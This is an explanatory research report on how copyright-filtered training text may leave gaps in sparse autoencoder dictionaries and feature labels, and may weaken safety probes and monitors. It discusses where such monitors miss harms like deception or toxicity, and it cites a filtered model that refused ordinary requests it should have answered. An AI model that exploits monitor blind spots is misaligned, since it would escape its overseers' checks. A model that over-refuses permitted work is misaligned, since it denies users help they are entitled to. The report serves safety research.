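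If the threshold is $t$ and the retention ratio is $r$, concepts fall below the threshold when their original frequency was between $t$ and $t/r$. In this example, that range is 8 to 26 mentions per 100 million tokens. For concepts a hundred times as common in the removed text as in the remaining text, it is 8 to about 200.

The first range looks narrow, but many concepts may lie in it. Under Zipf's law, the number of concepts with a frequency above $f$ is proportional to $1/f$. To stay above the threshold, a concept now needs an original frequency of $t/r$ instead of $t$, so the fraction that still qualifies is

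$$\frac{\text{concepts more frequent than } t/r}{\text{concepts more frequent than } t} = \frac{r/t}{1/t} = r$$

If this holds for concepts that are ten times as common in the removed books, only about 31% of the concepts that had a feature would keep it. Most of those losing a feature would be the rarest ones, such as particular characters or fictional places. If a concept like betrayal occurs once per million tokens and is also ten times as common in the removed books, it would fall from 100 to 31 mentions per 100 million tokens, still well above the threshold.

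Li's dictionaries for Pythia-70M are smaller, with 16,384 features, which puts the threshold near one mention in 16,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once per million tokens is about 60 times too rare. Even without the removal, a dictionary of this size would lack features for most concepts specific to books, because it has more common concepts to represent.

A removal could still affect a small dictionary's features for very broad patterns. Whole books make up 15.0% of the Pile and 2.9% of Pile Uncopyrighted. If a pattern occurred once per 1,000 tokens in whole books and nowhere else, perhaps a certain way of narrating a character's silent thoughts, its frequency would fall from about one in 6,700 tokens to one in 34,000, from well above the threshold to well below it. Few concepts are likely to be so common in books and so rare everywhere else.

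These calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence, especially for small dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues measured the threshold in a single model, using named things like cities and foods. Their smallest dictionary had about 60 times as many features as Li's and used a different rule to limit how many are active. A simple count gives some independent support for the conclusion about small dictionaries. Li's rule allows 32 of the 16,384 features to be active on each token, so if all 32 are always active, the average feature is active on one token in 512. A feature for a concept found once in 16,000 tokens would be far more specialised than the average feature.

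### Can several features stand in for one?

The refusal experiment illustrates the difficulty of using a combination of features in place of a missing one. The Pile dictionary did contain information about refusal, but it was spread over dozens of features. Kissane and colleagues could combine them because they already had the refusal direction to match, which someone browsing the dictionary's labels would not have.

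The nearest single feature may also be too broad. In the Pile dictionary, the feature most closely aligned with refusal seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, often activating on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". A monitor built on it might flag a history essay as readily as a dangerous request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile has plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so the narrower concept would be a poor use of one of the dictionary's roughly 32,000 features.

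Missing text is only one reason a search for a feature can fail. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, also point to the part of the model that supplies the activations, the design of the dictionary, and an encoder that fails to activate the right feature. Sometimes a specialised feature activates in place of a general one, which stays off where a reader would expect it to be on. The dictionary's settings also affect which features it recovers. In one test with artificial data that the survey cites, a dictionary using the TopK rule recovered 98% of the known features with 20 active at a time, but only 23% with 50. A researcher who found a gap in a dictionary trained on Pile Uncopyrighted would have to rule out these explanations before attributing the gap to the removal of copyrighted text.

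### How much is chance?

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M with different seeds, using the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both their encoder directions and their decoder directions were similar enough. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger dictionaries on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

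Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activations well. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries in all and found that about 35% of a dictionary's features had no partner in any of the other eight. The features that activated least often, which are the most relevant to text removal, were the least likely to reappear.

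Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account of the same problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions. The features that almost never reappeared were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words. Switching off unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

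Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. The dictionary may therefore capture roughly the same information each time, while the features a researcher would label change from run to run.

Dictionaries trained with different random seeds may share fewer features when the model is bigger or there is less training data. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pile Uncopyrighted and found that 54% of features matched across two seeds for GPT-2, but only 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, where they used 150 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap.

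One missing feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the corpus caused the gap. The corpus does seem to have an effect beyond chance, however. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the two influences on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 12,288 features. It counts a feature as matched if any feature in the other dictionary has a similar decoder direction:

| What differs between the dictionaries | Features with a match |
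|---|---|
| Only the seed, both trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Only the seed, both trained on TinyStories | 56% |
| Pile Uncopyrighted or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Pile Uncopyrighted or TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

OpenWebText contains web pages, RedPajama is a broad pretraining corpus, and TinyStories contains simple synthetic stories. Even dictionaries trained on the two broadest corpora, Pile Uncopyrighted and RedPajama, had only about half as many matching features as dictionaries that differed only in random seed. The comparison covers one small model, and the looser matching rule probably overstates all the figures. Replacing an entire corpus is a much bigger change than removing a quarter of one, so a legal removal should have a smaller effect than these differences suggest.

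### Would standard scores reveal a gap?

A dictionary can do well on the usual tests while having different features from a better-trained one. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. With only 5 million tokens, a dictionary came close to the reference on reconstruction. It also did about as well when the researchers tried to detect a known concept from a single feature. Its individual features were another matter. These are the shares of features that strictly matched one in the reference dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, by the same standard that Paulo and Belrose used:

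| Training tokens | BatchTopK dictionary | ReLU dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of the TopK rule that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Features that partly matched could respond to very different text. In one pair of ReLU features with moderately similar directions, the feature from the 5-million-token dictionary responded to medical words, and its match in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

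Not all of this mismatch is due to the smaller amount of data, since even dictionaries trained on identical data share only some of their features. The experiment also kept a random 1% of the activations, which leaves every concept at roughly the same frequency per token, whereas removing text for legal reasons changes those frequencies and can eliminate some concepts. Ghosh and colleagues tested one uneven selection, in which they chose activations to be as different from one another as possible. This produced features that were easier to describe than those from random selection in 79% of comparisons, but the dictionaries generally reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

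Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary has learned the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) studies a setting where those features are known. It reports conditions in which a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations with very little error but gives only a small minority of the true features their own directions. The paper describes these conditions as unfavourable, so they may not be typical of dictionaries for language models.

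The two Qwen dictionaries had a similar problem with real text. On chat, the Pile dictionary explained 75.4% of the variance in the activations and the chat dictionary explained 81.2%. That gap is modest compared with the more than 32 features needed to match one, and it appears only when both dictionaries are tested on the same text. The Pile dictionary explained 80.8% on its own corpus, so a researcher who tested each dictionary only on the kind of text it was trained on would have concluded that they were about equally good.

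## Which public dictionaries and feature labels rest on legally filtered text?

Many researchers who inspect an open model download a dictionary that someone else trained. Legal filtering could have left gaps in that dictionary, depending on the text its makers used, which their papers often describe in a single line of an appendix. Some authors also write "the Pile" when they used Pile Uncopyrighted, the copy without Books3 and four other parts.

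### When "the Pile" means the filtered copy

Van der Ben and colleagues use "the Pile" for both their main labelling corpus and the text used to train the dictionaries they tested, but the dataset address in their appendix is that of monology's filtered copy. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* names the Pile as the source of its activations, then specifies 800 million tokens from a version without the copyrighted contents. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to harmful requests in eight languages, names the filtered copy correctly but cites the paper that introduced the original Pile, which lists Books3 among the contents.

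SAEBench comes with more than 200 dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which Karvonen and colleagues trained in seven designs and three sizes. According to their paper, they used the Pile to train the dictionaries and to test the feature labels. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse features, also lists settings for the label test on its page for one dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The dataset listed there is monology's filtered copy of the Pile, but the other settings match the paper: 2 million tokens, 128-token passages and 1,000 features. At least some SAEBench label tests therefore used the filtered copy. Karvonen and colleagues probably trained the dictionaries on it too, since it was by then much easier to download than the original, but this is unconfirmed.

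Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every paper report the name, size and subject matter of its labelling corpus. Two versions of a corpus may share a name, so papers should also give the dataset's address.

### What text did the main suites use?

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The dictionaries' training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data for Gemma 1. Google hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't check which books it includes or whether legal filtering removed any.

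*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on SlimPajama, a public corpus, keeping its proportions of web pages, code, books and other sources. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama, whose book portion originally combined Books3 with old books from Project Gutenberg. The training text therefore probably included modern books.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models on a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages filtered for educational quality. The corpus probably contains very little fiction, so these dictionaries could lack many of the same concepts for a reason unrelated to copyright.

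OpenAI trained a dictionary for GPT-4o on pretraining text that it hasn't published. OpenAI built the dictionary for a 2025 study of how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave more broadly.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar used a text mixture from dictionaries that Andy Arditi released. The mixture is 64% Pile Uncopyrighted, 35% conversations with chatbots and 1% text from research on misbehaving models.

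| Dictionaries | Model | Dictionary corpus | Labelling corpus | Is the dictionary corpus disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | "The Pile", version unconfirmed | Pile Uncopyrighted, in at least some tests | Partly |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data | Probably Pile Uncopyrighted, on Neuronpedia | Origin only |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
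| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | Held-out SlimPajama | Yes |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | FineWeb-Edu | A refusal example, used to pick features | Yes |
| OpenAI's dictionary | GPT-4o | Pretraining text | Unclear | Origin only |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 64% Pile Uncopyrighted, 35% chat, 1% other | Harmful requests, used to pick features | Yes |
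| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Pile Uncopyrighted | Pile Uncopyrighted, C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code | Yes |
| *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, GELU-1L | Pile Uncopyrighted | Unclear | Yes |

At least three of the nine rely wholly or mainly on Pile Uncopyrighted, and SAEBench is probably a fourth. The nine are a selection of well-known and recent work, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

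The chat text in Upadhyaya and Sikdar's mixture addresses one known weakness of Pile Uncopyrighted, since an earlier comparison found that a dictionary trained on chat represents refusal much better, but it doesn't replace the missing books. If the sample follows the Pile's training weights, whole books make up about 1.9% of the mixture (about 9 million of its 500 million tokens), and all of them date from before 1919. If the mixture had used the full Pile instead, whole books would have made up about 9.6%.

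Their study also shows why a gap in the dictionary could matter in practice. They picked the five features whose activity best predicted harmful answers, then switched them off while the model ran. For requests in Hindi, the share of harmful answers fell from 27% to 8% in Llama and from 51% to 20% in Qwen. This method doesn't need labels, but it only works with features in the dictionary. If a harmful behaviour depends on a concept that has no feature, researchers can't switch that concept off directly.

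### Does the dictionary's text match the model's?

A dictionary trained on filtered text isn't necessarily missing anything that the model represents. That depends on whether the model's own training text included the removed material. For the modern books in Books3, the dictionaries fall into four groups:

| Were the books in the training text? | Examples | What a missing feature could mean |
|---|---|---|
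| The model's, but not the dictionary's | Li's dictionaries for Pythia-70M; those in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* for Pythia-160M; Upadhyaya and Sikdar's for Llama 3.1 8B | The model may represent the concept anyway |
| Both | Llama Scope, probably | The concept may be too rare for a dictionary of that size |
| Neither | GELU-1L, and probably Apertus-8B | The model may never have learned the concept |
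| Unknown | All dictionaries for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-4o | Any of these |

The main concern is that a dictionary trained without the books may miss concepts the model learned from them. A concept that occurs only in those books adds nothing to the dictionary's loss, so nothing in training leads the dictionary to learn a feature for it, however well the model represents it.

Even if the model and the dictionary were both trained on the books, the dictionary has a limited number of features, so a concept from the books must be frequent enough to get one. If neither was trained on them, a feature may be missing because the model lacks the concept. But the model might also have learned it from reviews or fan pages that are rare in the dictionary's text, in which case the missing feature is a gap in the dictionary.

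Llama 3.1 8B belongs to a generation of models that Meta is known to have trained on Books3. If Llama Scope's corpus contains what it appears to, the model has public dictionaries trained with and without modern books. Llama Scope and the dictionaries by Upadhyaya and Sikdar both cover every layer and come in a size of about 32,000 features, but nobody appears to have compared them on passages from novels. A comparison would be rough, because one set was also trained on chat and the two sets use different rules for limiting active features. The difference might also be small, since Jia and Nagaraj found no measurable effect of Books3 on Llama 8B's ability to fill in names from particular books.

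Companies that train their own dictionaries can avoid the mismatch by using the model's pretraining text or something very close to it, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet. In a comparison of large dictionary suites, He et al. list the corpora behind the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries as proprietary, so outsiders can't check them. Gemma Scope is a less exact match because its dictionaries were trained on text resembling the data for Gemma 1, while the models are from the Gemma 2 family. Academic researchers are more likely to work with a mismatch because they have to use text they can lawfully download.

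### Other mismatches

A model's training data can match its dictionary's on one removed collection and differ on another. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit. Pile Uncopyrighted, a filtered copy of the Pile, leaves out OpenWebText2, which EleutherAI collected in a similar way. GPT-2 dictionaries built from this copy were therefore trained without that collection. This probably matters less than the loss of books, since much similar web text remains.

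For Apertus, part of the mismatch is in the opposite direction. The web pages in Pile Uncopyrighted were crawled in 2020 or earlier and never went through the Apertus developers' opt-out filter, so Van der Ben and colleagues probably trained their Apertus dictionary on some pages of a kind that the developers had excluded. This shouldn't hide anything the model learned, but the dictionary could use up some features on text that the model handles poorly.

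Language is a bigger problem for that dictionary, because Apertus is multilingual and the Pile is overwhelmingly English. The dictionary therefore likely has too few features for what the model learned in German, French or Italian. The mechanism is the same as for missing books, although copyright is not the cause, and a relevant measurement exists for language.

Lieberum and colleagues tested the Gemma 2 dictionaries on several parts of the Pile. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The dictionaries did worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because the dictionary corpus is mostly English. The dictionaries did best on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because these are formulaic, so a good score on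 one kind of text may only reflect that the text is easy.

### Where do Neuronpedia's labels come from?

Even if a dictionary contains the right feature, a label based on unsuitable text can mislead people. Many researchers first see the Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, which shows a short label and some example passages for each one.

Neuronpedia's page for a 16,384-feature dictionary from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B lists Pile Uncopyrighted in its "Dataset" field. Google trained the dictionary on its own text, so the field can't refer to the training data. It probably doesn't refer to the text used for the page's reconstruction scores either. Those scores were calculated from 409,600 and 4,096,000 tokens, exactly the totals for the 3,200 and 32,000 passages of 128 tokens that Karvonen and colleagues use as standard and took from OpenWebText.

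Most likely, Neuronpedia ran the model on Pile Uncopyrighted to find the example passages, and a language model wrote the labels from them. The page confirms only that SAEBench's separate label test used the filtered copy. The dictionary scored 0.83 on that test.

That score provides almost no evidence about long prose. If the 2 million tokens follow the training weights, about 58,000 of them come from whole books, which is less than half the length of an average book in Books3. None of the 2 million come from film subtitles, or from modern novels except any in the web crawl.

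If the displayed labels also come from the filtered copy, Gemma Scope could have a different fault from the Pythia dictionaries. Google's text may have included modern fiction, and training may have produced a feature that responds to characters who hide their motives. In the filtered copy, the passages that activate this feature most strongly might be court opinions about fraud. The feature would then be labeled as being about fraud cases, and the label would do well in a test on similar text. A researcher looking for a feature related to hidden motives might overlook it.

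### How much do label scores depend on the corpus?

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's label score changes with the corpus used to label it. They used SAEBench dictionaries for Pythia-160M and trained their own for Apertus-8B, the first for that model. For each model, they aimed to sample about 250 random features that activated on the test text. Google's Gemini Flash labelled each feature with a description based on the ten passages that most strongly activated it, then scored that description. They repeated the process on Pile Uncopyrighted, C4, Wikipedia and a corpus of GitHub code.

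They scored each description in four ways:

- **Simulation** asks a model to predict the strength of the feature from the description, and correlates the predictions with the real activations.
- **Detection** asks a model which passages activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** marks certain words in a passage and asks whether they are the ones that fit the description.
- **Purity** measures whether the strongest activations all occur in passages about the described concept.

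To see whether features keep their scores from one corpus to another, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's scores across corpora. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the corpus changes, while a value near 0 means a feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor.

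| Scoring method | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Detection | 0.151 | 0.414 |
| Fuzzing | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Purity | 0.122 | 0.110 |

All eight values are poor. The average scores don't show this, because gains for some features offset losses for others. For Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. Rewording a description without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect, with detection values of 0.824 for Pythia and 0.926 for Apertus. Comparing the descriptions wouldn't reveal the problem either. For one feature, five sets of passages from the same corpus produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

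Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. In their main text, the corpus accounts for 50% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus. In the full table in their appendix, it accounts for 46% on Apertus, with a plausible range of 37% to 57%, and 60% on Pythia. Dictionary design accounts for 15% on Apertus and 1% on Pythia in the same table. The five sources they compared add up to about 100%, so the percentages appear to leave out lasting differences between features. The corpus therefore accounts for about half of the variation that these choices introduce, not half of all the variation in scores.

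A low ICC can also arise without any change of corpus. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages from the same corpus, the ICC for detection was 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus, no better overall than when they changed the corpus. This is partly because the features all had similar scores in that experiment, which left little lasting difference between them for the ICC to measure. The table alone therefore can't show how much of the instability comes from the corpus.

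### Is the instability an error?

Van der Ben and colleagues caution that some of the change in scores between corpora may be real, because a feature may respond to a subject that is common in one corpus and rare in another. A different score on Wikipedia would then be accurate. They argue that this can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, because both are general web text. In the simulation test, the ten best-scoring features on those two corpora overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would predict.

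That argument is weaker than it looks, because general web pages make up only about a quarter of Pile Uncopyrighted by training weight. The rest includes research papers, court opinions, patents and code, so a feature for legal citations could easily have many good examples in that dataset and few in C4. The overlap figure is also a coarse measure, since two random sets of ten drawn from 190 features would share only about half a feature on average.

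Another reason the experiment probably understates how many features depend on the corpus is that it compares only the Pythia features that had an activating passage in all four corpora, which were 190 of the 258 that had one in the filtered Pile. It leaves out the features that stop activating altogether when the text changes, which are the ones most affected. Each corpus also contributed just 320,000 tokens, in passages of 32 tokens. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would usually not appear, and one that takes a page to develop wouldn't fit into a passage.

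None of the four corpora has a collection of modern novels or subtitles. The results show that labels and their scores can change a great deal with the text, but not how the labels would look if the removed books were put back. To find out, someone would have to label the same features on both the full Pile and the filtered copy, with enough repeated samples from each to separate the effect of the books from chance.

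## Which harms could safety tools fail to recognise?

A missing feature or a wrong label matters more for finding unknown problems than for detecting known ones. A company that worries its chatbot will help people write phishing emails can train a probe to detect such requests without using a dictionary. If the company wants to know what else might be wrong with the chatbot, it has no examples to train a probe on, and searching a dictionary won't reveal a problem that has no feature.

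### Known and unknown harms

Peng and colleagues use this difference to explain why SAEs have a mixed record. In the tasks where SAEs have disappointed, the researcher names the concept in advance. In one comparison they cite, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including a linear classifier and a direct question to a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE features did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better for getting a given concept into a model's answers. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

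SAEs have done better when the researcher doesn't know the concept beforehand. Anthropic researchers had a model write a couplet and found that a feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as the first line was finished. The second line ended in "rabbit", so the model had apparently chosen its rhyme in advance. In an example closer to safety, researchers used SAE features to find out what people reward when they rate chatbot answers. They found that in some of the ratings, people often preferred toxic answers.

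Peng and colleagues argue that this kind of discovery can tolerate unreliable features, because a researcher can check the result without the SAE. If a feature suggests that raters prefer toxic answers, someone can label the answers for toxicity and count how often raters preferred the toxic ones. This check would expose a misleading label but not a missing feature, because the researcher would have nothing to check. Gaps in the dictionary corpus therefore do the most damage to discovery, the work for which SAEs are most useful.

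One view is that the most important problems involve concepts people can already name. If that is right, gaps in dictionaries matter little for safety, and the question is whether probes detect those concepts well enough.

### Do probes work on new kinds of text?

A probe that works well on one kind of text may fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model's activations show that it can answer a question from the information it has. The researchers used 2,000 questions about short passages to train a linear probe for Gemma 2 and to pick the best single features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 131,000. On new questions of the same kind, the probe was right about 90% of the time and the best features about 80%.

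Neither the probe nor the dictionary's features were reliable on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations with missing variables, at least in the later of the two layers tested. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities' ages, where a few of the features did reasonably well. The features did badly on yes/no questions. In the earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for each of these three kinds of question, but they were not the ones that had scored best on the original passages. Combining several features improved accuracy only on the original kind of question.

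A probe can therefore miss some harms because of the examples used to train it, even if nothing is missing from the model or the dictionary. If a team can lawfully collect examples of deception only from court records, its probe might miss a chatbot that deceives a user in casual conversation. The team would notice only if it also tested the probe on conversations.

### What happens when researchers remove toxic text?

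A probe also can't detect a harm unless the model represents it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately removed or added harmful text. They did this for safety reasons, but copyright complaints target some of the same text they removed.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the Pile and C4. To remove toxic documents, they used Perspective, an automatic classifier that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and similar content. In other versions, they left out whole groups of sources. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples to recognise toxic text, and separately measured how often it produced toxic text itself. These are the changes relative to a model trained on the full Pile:

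| Text removed from the Pile | Share of data removed | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents, light filter | 2.6% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| Toxic documents, medium filter | 9.2% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| Toxic documents, strict filter | 39.9% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
| All book collections | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
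| Chat, email, subtitles and similar text | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

The row for books is the closest to a direct test of legal filtering on a safety tool, since content moderators use fine-tuned classifiers of this kind, though it doesn't involve a dictionary or a probe. Removing books reduced recognition slightly more than removing a similar amount of text chosen for its toxicity, probably because the Pile's books contain more profane, toxic and sexual language than its other sources, as Longpre and colleagues found.

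The effect is small and comes from one training run. Removing the sources least connected with toxicity, such as code or biomedical papers, changed recognition by a few tenths of a percent, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The group of books also included Project Gutenberg, which a copyright filter would keep. But Pile Uncopyrighted lacks both the modern books and OpenWebText2, a combination that Longpre and colleagues didn't test.

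The average also understates the loss on difficult examples. After the strictest filter removed 39% of the text in C4, the score for recognising machine-written hate speech fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, where 100 is perfect. On the hardest test, which used examples designed to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining.

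### Is toxicity harder to find inside a filtered model?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. They suspected that a model has to squeeze rare concepts into directions that it also uses for other things. To measure this, they defined the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

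$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j \right|$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means another concept lies along the same line. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, one group of patterns had high entanglement when it was rare in the training data. With more examples, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8.

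For a more realistic test, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25%. They then trained toxicity probes on every attention head, a component through which a model moves information between tokens. With 25% 4chan, the average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than with none. The number of heads with very accurate probes rose more clearly, and a safety tool would use those heads. They measured entanglement only in the tiny model, so it is a likely but untested explanation for the results in the larger ones.

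The difference was much greater when they used the probes to change the model's behaviour. They shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model wrote, a technique called steering. These are the toxicity scores of the resulting text, out of 100:

| Steering | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 |

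The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text, while strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the other. Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

This is evidence that a model can learn too little about a harm for safety tools to work well on it. But C4 had already been filtered for obscene words, so the comparison is between almost no toxic text and a great deal of it. Copyright removals usually leave more toxic text behind, so removing books would probably reduce control over toxic output much less than this table suggests.

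### Why can models still recognise missing medical text?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a corpus of educational web pages, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest filtered ones scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

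A linear probe could still separate medical tokens from others in these models almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions, the one pretrained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests.

One proposed explanation for the contrast between medical and toxic text is vocabulary. Medical text is full of terms that a filtered model has hardly ever seen, so the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words used in a hostile way. If this explanation is right, legal filtering should impair recognition of manipulation or veiled threats more than recognition of a subject with its own vocabulary.

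The model trained without whole medical documents learned refusal badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. This is a concern for legal filtering because copyright removals take out whole documents. The filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without any text on weapons might recognise a question as unfamiliar and technical but not distinguish a dangerous question from a harmless one in the same field.

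### Illegal sexual material

The law on child sexual abuse material restricts the examples needed to build and test a detector, as well as the training text. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that creating or possessing such material was illegal in all contexts. Developers and child protection organisations therefore could not test directly whether a model would produce it, and most companies relied on indirect methods. British law bans "paedophile manuals" as well as images.

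Removing child sexual abuse material from training data probably changes a model's concepts very little, judging by its small share of the image dataset LAION-5B. The ban on holding examples is a larger problem because it prevents a team from checking whether a dictionary feature responds to the illegal material. The team can use lawful examples of sexual content and of references to children to build a detector for text that combines the two. This detector would probably also flag court judgments, medical advice and survivors' accounts, and the team couldn't measure how much illegal material it missed.

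Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* warns that cleaning a model's training data may not stop it from creating such images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, says in the article that companies face legal risk when they try to make their models safer. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from stricter federal law. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their models.

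The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* set out a plan to let organisations test whether a model's safeguards work. Its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child abuse images. Testing safeguards would show whether a model refuses. But permission to test might not allow a company to keep a labelled collection of the material, so it wouldn't necessarily help anyone train a probe.

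The evidence here is about the law, and mostly about images. It doesn't show how well a language model represents this kind of abuse or how often existing detectors miss it.

### Insecure code

Removing code because of its licence is less likely to stop tools from detecting known security flaws. A buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, looks much the same in openly licensed code as in the Linux kernel. Security advisories and programming forums also explain such flaws in prose. Heindrich and colleagues note that earlier work has found SAE features for errors in code.

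The labelled examples are also much easier to get, because a researcher can normally use copyleft code such as the Linux kernel to train a probe. Publishing the examples with the probe might require more care with the licences.

Safety tools are more likely to miss flaws that depend on the habits of one large project, especially if nobody has described them elsewhere. The same may be true of beginners' mistakes. A probe could still learn to detect either kind of flaw once somebody had described it, but a dictionary trained only on permissively licensed code might have no feature that would lead a researcher to notice it.

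These expectations are inferred from how code overlaps, not from a measurement. Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained without code recognised toxic language as well as one trained with it, but this doesn't show whether it would recognise insecure code.

### Deceit in fiction

Most lies consist of ordinary words, so deceit rarely has its own vocabulary. Rathi and Radford's explanation implies that a model could be poor at recognising deceit if many examples of it, including those in modern novels, are removed from its training data.

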